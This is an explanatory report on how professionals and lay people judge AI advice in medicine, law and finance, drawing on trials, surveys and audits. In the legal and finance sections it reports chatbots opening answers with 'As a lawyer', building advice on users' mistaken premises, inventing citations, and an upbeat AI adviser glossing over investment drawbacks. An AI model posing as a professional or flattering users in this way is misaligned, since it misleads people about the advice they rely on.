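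With AI support, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that the software cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to a January 2026 ecancer report on the trial.

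If ordinary reading found 738 cancers at screening and another 262 came to light before the next one, then, based on the trial's figures, AI-supported reading of the same number of women would find about 950 at screening, and about 230 would come to light later. That is more than 200 extra cancers found at screening, but only about 30 fewer appearing between screenings. Some of the remaining extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and treating them would do her no good.

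The Swedish trial found that radiologists who used AI did not miss more cancers, but it has not yet shown that the women live longer. It also tested only one way of using the software, with a radiologist reading every scan. That is compatible with what most patients in the Dallas survey wanted, which was AI as a second reader and not on its own. A hospital that wanted the software to work alone could not use the trial to justify overruling its patients.

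Even so, patients may not picture how AI would change their screening. American hospitals usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so a woman in Dallas who is offered AI as a second reader gains an extra check. Under the Swedish arrangement, software replaced one of the two radiologists for most women. Women who tell a survey they would accept AI as "a second reader" could therefore be supporting an arrangement with fewer doctors than they have now.

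Many patients are undecided about AI. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports whether 51 patients at a Belgian hospital would use an AI tool that helps decide who needs a biopsy. Twenty-three were willing, 23 were unsure and 5 refused, although most agreed that AI could improve diagnosis. Among those who were unsure or refused, the most common strong worry was losing human contact (52%), followed by who would answer for errors (48%). In the United States, the share of people open to AI as part of their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42%, according to a national survey by Ohio State University's medical centre, summarised in the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026).

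The Belgian physicians also had doubts, but about different things. In interviews, 11 of them focused on whether the software was reliable, whether anyone had validated it and whether its results mattered for treatment. One radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". The 16 patients in interviews and focus groups wanted a doctor to be responsible for the diagnosis, and found it hard to understand where the software's information came from. Participants also considered a mistake by AI less acceptable than a mistake by a doctor.

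## Law: how well lawyers and clients judge AI

In the medical experiments, researchers worked out which answers were right before asking people which they trusted. The closest equivalent in law skipped that step, so it shows whose advice people prefer but not whether they are right to prefer it.

### ChatGPT against three lawyers

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) compared legal advice from ChatGPT-4o with advice from lawyers in three online experiments with 288 people. The researchers prepared 18 requests for help with British traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real questions on a Reddit forum. Three specialist lawyers, one of them a member of the research team, answered the requests without seeing ChatGPT's replies.

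In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half the participants in the first experiment saw a label naming the source.

| Experiment | Participants | Source shown? | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
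| 2 | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on lawyers' advice, but only by half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. When labels named the source, the difference could have been due to chance. The labels raised the lawyers' average by 0.56 points and ChatGPT's by 0.19, so people may be more willing to act on advice because it comes from a lawyer. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from comparing two groups of 50.

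In the third experiment, 110 new participants rated each unlabelled answer from 1 (definitely written by an AI) to 6 (definitely written by a lawyer). Based on these ratings, the average participant, given one answer from each source, would pick out the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some people in the earlier experiments may therefore have suspected that ChatGPT wrote the advice and still preferred it.

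Three of ChatGPT's answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer". Participants in the first two experiments read these phrases, but Schneiders and colleagues deleted them for the third. Anyone who didn't know the source could easily have thought a lawyer wrote those answers, which may have added to ChatGPT's lead.

Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but harder to read, scoring 72 against 57 on an index where higher scores mean more difficult text. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it doesn't fit the medical study by Shekar and colleagues, whose participants preferred AI answers that they found slightly easier to understand. The lawyers may instead have been at a disadvantage because they rarely give clients one-paragraph answers and nobody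 edited their prose.

The experiments did not measure whether the advice was correct, or whether following it would have helped the participants. In one request, a man says the council has refused him planning permission for a metal fence. ChatGPT advised him to comply with the council and consult a professional. The lawyer replied that the man needs no permission if the fence meets certain height limits, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, a participant who preferred ChatGPT's answer might have given up a fence he was entitled to build.

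In another request, a man said his father had received a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name and discussed the offence, while the lawyer worked out which Act the ticket was probably issued under. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that this kind of failure, in which a chatbot bases its advice on the user's mistake about the law, is the most worrying and probably the most common. The user is unlikely to notice because the advice agrees with what he already believed.

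### What lawyers make of AI advice

Many lawyers use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work, and a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates did, up from 80% a year earlier. These figures don't measure how much lawyers trust the tools.

Interviews with public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, show lawyers' doubts about AI in more detail. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), one complained that the AI in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases, often cites real cases that don't support the point. Another got the wrong statute from ChatGPT but found the answer after more prompting. Both could spot the mistakes because they knew how to check the AI's answers. Interviews can't show how common such experiences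 are.

Hiding the source would show whether professionals object to the answers themselves or to the use of AI. Evaluators in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared legal summaries by AI models and by a human expert, apparently without knowing which was which. They gave the human's summaries the lowest scores and found some too brief. Some evaluators mistook them for AI output and complained that they lacked depth, which suggests that these evaluators expected AI to be superficial. The human may have kept the summaries short because the task was only an exercise. Summarising a document also depends much less on the client's help than advising on a dispute does.

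Professional graders seem to catch things that AI graders miss. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how AI models did on part of a Polish legal qualifying exam. GPT-4o and the human examiners gave similar marks for style, but GPT-4o rated the models' legal reasoning far more highly and overlooked many of the weaknesses the examiners found. The examiners may have known they were marking AI, so prejudice could explain some of the difference.

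The lawyers who judged AI most harshly had reviewed advice to people in serious trouble. In the United States, anyone may explain the law in general terms, but usually only a licensed lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, built a test of this boundary from 65 court cases about non-lawyers who had given legal help in areas such as immigration and foreclosure. They turned each case into a conversation in which a user makes three requests, which they ran on 23 chatbots released since 2023.

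An AI model classified 58.4% of the 26,910 responses as legal advice of the kind that courts reserve for lawyers. Newer chatbots gave such advice more often. Claude Fable 5 gave it far more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out before Anthropic stopped treating legal advice as a hazard in the document that guides its models. Escher and colleagues conclude that newer chatbots are also less likely to recommend a lawyer, but that trend was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

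The 58.4% figure doesn't measure quality, because flawless advice would also count towards it. To assess quality, four lawyers each reviewed ten conversations in their own field. They found much of the advice incomplete, misleading or dangerous, and their main complaint was that the chatbots failed to ask for essential facts. In immigration cases, some of the suggested steps could have brought migrants to the attention of officials who wanted to deport them.

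The lawyers knew they were reading AI-written text. They had read the original court case and seen the researchers' labels, and they had no human lawyer's advice for comparison. Their reviews are good evidence that the chatbots fall short of competent legal service, but not that users would have done better without the chatbots.

A small experiment in China supports the lawyers' complaint about missing facts. For *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other students read about real civil disputes for two minutes each, then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential, compared with 68.1% for the other students. A lawyer who tests a chatbot with her own careful description may therefore overestimate how well it works for lay users.

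Lawyers also have an interest in limiting who can practise law. Escher and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers start more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few cases of serious harm in a year. Either non-lawyers do less damage than the profession fears, or their clients often don't realise that bad advice caused the harm.

Clients are sometimes more cautious than their lawyers. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) describes companies that restrict how their outside law firms may use AI. In the paper's economic model, a client permits AI when little is at stake and forbids it on matters where an error or a leak would do too much harm. A more accurate tool would reduce only part of that worry, because a client concerned about confidentiality also cares where its documents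 go.

### How often legal tools invent authorities

An AI tool hallucinates when it invents a legal authority or misstates a real one. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), an earlier evaluation found that paid legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although their makers advertised some of them as hallucination-free. A separate 2024 study found that general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of questions about federal court cases. Both results concern older tools.

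More recent evidence covers general models. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested OpenAI's models on writing the sort of documents in which courts had found invented cases, and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, more than an August 2024 version of GPT-4o did. OpenAI has released newer models since. The 6.57% is not comparable with the 17% to 33%, which counts faulty answers rather than faulty citations.

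A 6.57% error rate per citation can still put invented cases in many documents. If errors were independent, the chance that a brief with 10 citations contained at least one invented case would be 1 − 0.9343¹⁰, or about 49%. With 20 citations it would be about 74%. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures, but newer models tend to include more citations. Anyone who files such a brief needs to check every citation, and a lay person may not know how. Escher and colleagues note that lay users often either don't verify legal information or ask a second chatbot to do it.

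Checking the citations in AI legal work doesn't show that the rest is sound. Zhang and colleagues report that in an October 2026 test of AI agents on longer legal tasks, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks.

### Lawyers who did not check

Court records show that lawyers also rely on AI too much. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods.

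Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October. Lawyers accounted for 587 of the 1,492 (39%) and people representing themselves for 885 (59%). Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The database can't show whether lawyers or people without lawyers check AI's work better, because nobody knows how many filings in either group used AI. People without lawyers account for 59% of the entries, but the database mixes federal and state courts, and they are much more common in state courts. Zhang and colleagues found that 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in federal courts involved a self-represented party in fiscal 2025, which would make 59% far more than their share. In state courts, about 75% of civil cases involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to Stanford's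 *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), which would make 59% unremarkable.

A lawyer who files a case invented by an AI tool has relied on the tool, but may not have trusted it. Lawyers often say they did not have time to check. Some seem to have misunderstood who was supposed to check. Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer who had worked for Donald Trump, gave his lawyer three cases he had found with Google's Bard, which he thought was a powerful search engine. They were fake, and his lawyer filed them. The judge did not sanction Cohen, partly because Cohen could expect a licensed lawyer to verify the cases.

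Specialist tools and training don't always help. Vaquill describes a federal appeal in which the lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the publisher of Westlaw. In Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer at fault chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the false account of real cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. An invented case is one of the easiest errors to find, because a search of a legal database will reveal it, but a false summary of a real case takes longer to catch because someone has to read the decision.

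The number of new cases seems to be falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and considers the total small. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully. The count doesn't show how much each factor contributed, and it omits falsehoods that no court noticed.

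### People who cannot afford a lawyer

Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to compare a chatbot with a web search, a free leaflet or no help at all. In Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023, nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, which a landlord can win when the tenant doesn't respond. Even mediocre advice might help a tenant who would otherwise do nothing.

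In the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Scaling justice* (2026), Demetrios Karis, an instructor at Bentley University, compares withholding AI from people without lawyers to withholding a life-saving medicine because it might have side effects. But patients can rely on a medicine because trials have shown that it does more good than harm, and legal self-help can fail that test. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) describes an Arizona project that gave tenants a website, not a chatbot, where they could look up defences and fill in court forms automatically.

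Perhaps the closest evidence on the results of AI legal help comes from American federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil filings and found that the share from self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar rise relative to prisoners' petitions, which chatbots presumably affected less.

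Cohen-Sasson could not observe who had used AI, so he looked for signs of it in the complaints, such as uniform sentence lengths and words that AI models use especially often. He focused mainly on free-form complaints rather than those written on a court form.

| Outcome of closed cases | Complaints with signs of AI | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
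| Plaintiff won, where a judgment named a winner | 6.4% (3 of 47) | 8.4% (28 of 333) |

The complaints with signs of AI cited more legal authorities but did worse in court, although the difference in wins could easily be due to chance. AI may have made weak claims look stronger without improving them, or encouraged people to file claims they would otherwise have sensibly dropped. Many recent cases are still open. The method will also have missed some AI users and flagged some people who wrote without AI.

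The table also compares AI users with other people who filed complaints. This is the wrong comparison for someone who would never have filed without AI, and so had no chance of winning. If AI brings more people to court and the share who win stays the same, more people will win, but more will also spend time and money on a case that fails.

Cohen-Sasson's figures suggest that many of the new self-represented plaintiffs would not otherwise have had a lawyer. Self-represented filings rose by an average of 2,271 a quarter, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by 1,017. Even if that entire fall came from plaintiffs choosing to represent themselves, it would explain only 45% of the rise. The estimate assumes that filings with lawyers would otherwise have stayed level, and some of the new plaintiffs didn't use AI. Still, it is relevant to the earlier point that a tool helps most when its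 users had no professional to turn to.

No finished trial appears to have measured whether people who get a chatbot's help with a legal problem end up better off than people who don't. Professionals and lay users may therefore find it harder to settle their disagreement in law than in the other two fields. A tester can compare a chatbot's diagnosis with what later turns out to be wrong with the patient, but the result of a lawsuit also depends on the opponent, the judge and the strength of the claim. Only a comparison of similar people with and without the tool would separate its effect from these other factors.

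AI can also help people without lawyers by assisting the court. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool that checks whether a default judgment meets the legal requirements and cites the documents for a human reviewer. The tool cut reviewers' errors by up to 62% on requirements that called for a long search. Stanford researchers will test it with the Los Angeles court, along with a second tool that gathers facts from people without lawyers and directs them to legal help.

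Bernal and Caspi's (2026) registered trial, *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, will count how many Los Angeles tenants file an answer, lose by default or face an eviction order. It seems to test redesigned court notices rather than AI, but a trial of a legal chatbot could use the same measures.

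## Finance: how well advisers and savers judge AI

Financial advice is easier to test than legal advice, because researchers can simulate what would happen to a saver's money if the saver followed it for 40 years. But economists and financial advisers don't entirely agree on what good advice is.

### What savers believe about AI

On 24 July 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some in the next year. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. The published figures don't cover trust in professional advisers, so they don't show whether young investors would rather ask a chatbot than an adviser.

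In the survey, 73% of these investors recognised that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check its sources. Yet 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on an AI tool's output. Since 73% and 38% add up to 111%, at least 11% of the sample must have held both views. Relying on AI alone may be sensible for someone investing £50, but not for someone investing her life savings.

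Many were also wrong about what happens when the advice is bad. About 44% believed that the rules on financial services cover information from AI, and 32% expected Britain's compensation scheme or financial ombudsman to pay them if AI advice went wrong. The FCA doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots, on the grounds that they aren't set up to give financial advice, though it would probably regulate a tool that a firm deploys specifically for that purpose. A saver who loses £5,000 on a chatbot's suggestion therefore has no such protection, but she might have it if a regulated adviser had suggested the same thing. She could be right about how often the chatbot errs and still underestimate what an error would cost her.

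New Zealanders seem warier. *Access to financial advice in New Zealand* (Financial Markets Authority, 2026) reports a September 2025 survey that asked 1,000 adults whether they would trust AI's advice on 14 financial products. The share who rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5 ranged from 28% for investment property to 41% for bank accounts. Simpler products tended to get higher ratings, as one would expect if people think AI handles easy questions better. The two surveys are compatible because the British one covered only young people who invest or might, and asked about AI tools in general.

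The New Zealand survey also shows what many savers would do without AI. Only 28% had used a financial adviser in the past year, and the most common obstacle to getting advice was cost, which 31% mentioned. Over the same period, 49% had asked their partner or family about money, and 23% had asked nobody.

### A consumer group's test

In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Its experts, some of whom worked on its money and legal helplines, marked the answers. Meta AI scored 55%, ChatGPT 64%, Copilot 68%, Gemini 69%, Google's AI Overviews 70% and Perplexity 71%.

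Each of these scores combines marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes warning people to see a professional, so it is not the share of correct answers. The scores also cover all four subjects, so they don't measure reliability on money questions alone. The companies have since replaced the models.

The researchers put a deliberate mistake in one money question, asking how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure, and a saver who followed it could have broken the tax rules. Legal chatbots fail in the same way when they base advice on a user's misunderstanding of the law.

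Which? also surveyed 4,189 adults and found that 47% of those who used AI to search the web trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. It called this a worrying mismatch with the quality of the answers. Trust and answer quality were measured on different scales, so we can't tell from these figures how large the mismatch is. The more worrying result is that ChatGPT, the tool people used most, came second to last.

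### A simulated lifetime of AI advice

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that savers are right to use AI. It examines what would happen if people followed AI's advice. The researchers first asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. They kept 952 people's messages after removing those that were too vague or that an AI tool seemed to have written. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and the requests averaged 27 words each.

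The researchers then built a model of an American's financial life from age 22 to at most 90. Simulated people earn wages, change jobs, become unemployed, pay tax, retire at 65 and invest in markets that rise and fall as they have in the past.

To combine the two, the researchers gave each of 1,000 simulated people a message for every year of life. Each message came from a real person of similar age, income and employment, with the numbers changed to match the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a smaller model turned the answer into dollar amounts. The simulation then drew that year's pay and investment returns, and the process repeated for the next year.

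In one example, a 25-year-old asked how to enjoy life more without sacrificing savings. The researchers gave the message to a simulated 26-year-old with an after-tax income of $62,223 a year. The advice was to keep an emergency fund and invest 15% to 25% of gross pay. The smaller model converted this advice into $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for safe savings and $12,445 for a broad stock fund.

Following such advice would bring most people closer to what economic theory recommends. A third of the real respondents owned no shares, and more than 20% in every age group had less than $10,000. In the simulation, nearly everyone came to own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and almost all had more than $10,000 by age 30. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. De Silva told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the advice isn't perfect but is better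 than the way many people make decisions.

The lifetime figures make the advice look better than it is, because simulated people follow it every year and real people would not. When the researchers applied the advice once to each respondent's actual finances, the share who owned stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The model also leaves out housing, insurance and borrowing, although "debt" was one of the most common words in people's messages.

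### Where the advice went wrong

GPT-5.2 often relied on rules of thumb. In the simulation, 31% of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. It also handled job loss badly. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 advised them to cut spending by about as much, even if they had plenty of savings. Under the economists' model, they would hardly have cut spending, because people save partly for such emergencies.

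Part of the problem was what people wrote to the chatbot. When the researchers replaced those messages with a detailed prompt that listed a person's finances and mentioned life-cycle planning, the advice relied less on round numbers and recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss. It still did not rebalance portfolios by selling some of what had risen to restore the intended mix. Professionals can therefore overrate a chatbot when they test it themselves, in finance as in law.

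The advice also varied with gender. Messages from women led to about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than messages from men. To find out why, the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender. In a single year, a message written by a woman and labelled as female lowered the recommended share of diversified stocks by 1.50 points. About 0.96 points came from what women wrote and 0.54 from the label alone.

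Neither a saver nor an adviser reading her conversations could discover the label's effect, because they would see only the answers to the messages she sent. Finding it took a test that changed one sentence and kept everything else the same.

The chatbot's advice also varies by chance. When the researchers submitted the same message five times, the recommended share of stocks typically varied by about 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation). Someone who tries the chatbot because a friend got good advice from it may get noticeably different advice.

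### Whose theory is the yardstick?

Choukhmane and colleagues judged the advice by life-cycle theory, academic economists' account of how people should spread their spending over their lives. The theory assumes that people generally value enjoyment now a little more than enjoyment later. GPT-5.2's advice to save fits the theory only for someone who values next year's enjoyment 3.4% more than this year's, which the researchers consider unrealistic. But the theory omits any wish to leave money to one's children. A mother with that wish might reasonably save more than the optimal amount under the theory, yet by this standard her extra saving would be an error.

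Financial advisers judge by a different standard, so they could approve advice that an economist marks as a mistake. More than 98% of GPT-5.2's recommended withdrawals in retirement were 4% of savings or less, in line with a rule that many advisers follow. In the economists' model, almost nobody should withdraw so little. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, which put one investment problem to leading models in 21 countries, also concludes that the models follow ordinary retail advice instead of academic finance.

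The finding that AI advice would improve people's finances depends on which group of experts sets the test. It is safest on points where the groups agree, such as having some emergency savings and not putting everything into one company's shares.

### Advice that fits the client

British and American advisers are expected to recommend investments that suit each client. To test whether AI advice does this, Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients who varied in age, income, savings, debt, investment timeline and stated tolerance for risk. They had GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models divide each client's money among 20 investment products. They then trained a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations, and checked which facts about the client that model relied on.

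Risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the weight in predicting how much GPT-4o put into shares, and 55% for GPT-5.4. To measure how concentrated the weight was, Ross and Lo squared each characteristic's fraction of it and added up the results. Ten equally important characteristics would score 0.1, and a decision that depended on only one would score 1. GPT-4o's decisions about shares scored 0.78.

Suppose a man of 64 with modest savings calls himself an aggressive investor. A good adviser would ask whether he could afford to lose a third of his money just before retirement. Advice based mostly on his own description could lead him to put far too much into shares, and he would probably like it because it matches how he sees himself.

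Newer models did better. GPT-5.4 gave more weight to other client characteristics, and when it decided how much to hold in cash, it relied most on how much ready money the client had. Web search made the models depend less on risk tolerance in some cases, but it made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more similar across clients.

Ross and Lo didn't test human advisers, so their audit can't show that people weigh a client's circumstances better. A 2026 study by Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues compared individuals, professional advisers and AI models. According to Choukhmane and colleagues, the models responded far more strongly to clients' attitudes to risk than people did, and gave noticeably different answers when asked again. These differences don't settle who is right, because an adviser who gives less weight to what a client says about risk may be considering the client's age and savings,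 or may be substituting her own preferences.

### Savers who preferred the worse adviser

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when AI advice is poor. Participants from a university each played an invented investor, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. An AI adviser asked about their preferences and then discussed four companies with them. The participants ranked the companies, and the researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

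In one part of the study, 29 people tried an adviser that used their stated preferences and one that didn't. With the personalised adviser, rankings scored 0.48 when it had understood the preferences correctly and −0.23 when it had misunderstood them, so in those cases it was steering people towards unsuitable companies. Rankings with the other adviser scored 0.11. Yet participants rated the two almost equally on trust. The only clear difference overall was that they thought the personalised one gave more of the knowledge they needed.

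In the other part, 31 people compared an adviser with an extroverted manner and one with a conscientious manner. The extroverted one used more positive language and tended to overlook an investment's serious drawbacks. People ranked companies less accurately after talking to it (0.12 against 0.26) but were more willing to use it again (5.5 out of 7 against 4.9). Those whose preferences both advisers had understood also felt more comfortable relying on the extroverted one.

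This is weak evidence about today's chatbots. The researchers used Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and reported no statistical test of the difference in ranking accuracy between the two manners. Participants also chose for invented investors, with no money at stake. Still, the result fits the experiments on physics and medicine, in which people who couldn't check an answer judged it largely by how it sounded.

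In a larger experiment on style with similar results, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026, *Trustworthy FinAInce*) showed 285 American adults financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community, keeping the recommendation and the facts the same. Some people saw the correct source label, others a false label or none. Style affected people's judgements more broadly than the labels did, and people preferred the planner's style even without a label.

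The researchers wrote the "planner's" advice themselves, so it did not draw on a planner's training. A company could presumably gain savers' trust by making its chatbot write like a planner, without improving the advice. Savers who prefer a professional may also be responding partly to how professionals write.

### Professional advisers against AI models

Advisers' own recommendations also have faults. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) had professionals and lay people advise hypothetical investors on how much to put into risky assets. Both groups adjusted their advice to the investors' circumstances broadly as theory recommends, and professionals tended to adjust it more. But the participants' own portfolios also influenced the advice in both groups.

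Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, found the same habit in 190 advisers at private banks in Western Europe. Advisers who held more shares themselves tended to have clients who held more, which could mean that clients who like risk choose advisers who do too. But the researchers also asked every adviser about the same ten fictional clients, and the advisers who took more risk with their own money were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. Because the clients were identical, this difference had to come from the advisers.

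The researchers gave the same ten clients to nine AI models in the published version of the study, which King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) summarises. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did, although some newer ones recommended more risk. The table shows the estimated value of £100,000 after 20 years and the yearly growth each figure implies.

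| Recommendation | Yearly growth | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average adviser, before fees | 4.27% | £230,700 |
| Average adviser, after a 1% yearly fee | 3.27% | £190,300 |
| Most cautious AI, no fee | 3.24% | £189,100 |

The adviser's lead of about £41,600 shrinks to £1,200 once the client pays a typical fee, and disappears if the fee exceeds 1.03% a year. A saver who asks a free chatbot may therefore end up about as well off as one who pays an adviser, even if the adviser is right that the chatbot is too cautious.

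The comparison favours advisers in one respect, because a riskier portfolio has a higher expected return whether or not it suits the client. The researchers argue that the extra caution hardly reduced long-term ups and downs, but a client who would panic and sell after a bad year might still be better off with a more cautious portfolio. The study also concerns wealthy clients. More than a third of the advisers' real clients had over $30 million, so we can learn little from the results about someone with £3,000 to invest.

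None of this shows how well advisers judge AI. The advisers answered the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, before ChatGPT existed. *AI Rewires Wealth Advice*, in the Los Angeles Business Journal, reports a more recent survey in which 56% of US registered investment advisers used generative AI, largely to reduce administrative work. These advisers may not trust AI to make recommendations, just as doctors who use it to write up notes may not.

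### People who think they are experts

The nearest evidence on how experts respond to AI's financial advice comes from people who consider themselves knowledgeable. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions on subjects such as credit cards, debt and retirement. Each decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. People chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so the dislike people develop after seeing an algorithm err couldn't explain the results.

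The AI advised some participants on every decision. It gave others no advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers had told this group that the AI would give advice only when its input seemed useful, but they chose those two decisions at random. The AI advised everyone on the last two decisions, and the table shows how often people switched to its recommendation.

| Self-rated financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes stayed silent |
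|---|---|---|
| Top 30% (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts followed the AI more often if it had sometimes been silent. Others tended to follow it less, and though that drop could be due to chance, the effect on the two groups differed significantly. The silences seem to have kept the experts from losing patience. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but held up when it was sometimes silent. Experts also reported less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, but this explained only a small part of the difference.

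The 38.2% is weaker evidence of under-reliance than it looks. The advice was always good, but when someone had already picked one of the two good options, the AI recommended the other, so refusing to switch did not lead to a worse choice. The silences helped most where switching mattered, and the experts in that group were more often right in the end. This part of the analysis was exploratory and involved few people.

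The effect of withholding the tool's advice depended more on how people rated their own skill than on how well they did. When the researchers measured skill by the accuracy of people's first answers instead, the effect no longer differed between stronger and weaker participants. A bank could therefore get its advisers to use a tool more by having it give advice less often, without making it more accurate. It is unknown whether this would work on qualified advisers, because the participants were online volunteers who rated their own skill, and none needed a licence to count as an expert.

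## Why professionals and the public disagree, and when that says something about the tool

Professionals and the public can disagree about an AI tool for at least seven reasons, and some don't concern how often the tool is wrong. A lawyer may distrust a chatbot because she has caught it inventing cases, because she last tried it in 2023, or because her clients now ask it for free the questions they used to pay her to answer. She would give the same survey answer in each case. But where the disagreement grows or disappears should depend on its cause, so we can often use evidence to tell the causes apart.

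### Professionals may notice errors that users miss

If professionals distrust a tool because they see its mistakes, their distrust is direct evidence about its reliability. In that case, professionals and the public should disagree most about answers that are hard for a layperson to check, such as whether a will is valid, and very little about answers anyone can test, such as a spreadsheet formula. Professionals should also trust the tool's wrong answers less than its right ones, because a doctor who distrusts both equally isn't telling them apart.

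*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how subject specialists test an AI system that answers questions about research papers. One checked whether the system had referred to the right sections of the paper. Another caught a logical inconsistency in which the system didn't treat two states as mutually exclusive. Most preferred a system to report that it lacks the information rather than guess. One specialist worried that believable mistakes would mislead the public, which is plausible, but the study didn't examine the public's judgement.

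*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that records, at each step of a task, whether a person trusts an AI too much, too little or about the right amount. Across hiring, financial and legal tasks, experts' trust was about right at 35 of 84 steps (42%), and non-experts' at 6 of 60 (10%). Non-experts trusted the AI too much at 20 of 27 steps in the financial task, but too little at 12 of 18 in the legal one. Experts did no better in hiring, where they trusted it too much at 15 of 34 steps, compared with 5 of 15 for non-experts. The gap between the groups is only suggestive, because the numbers are small, many steps come from the same person, and the system counts everyone as trusting too little at the start of a session.

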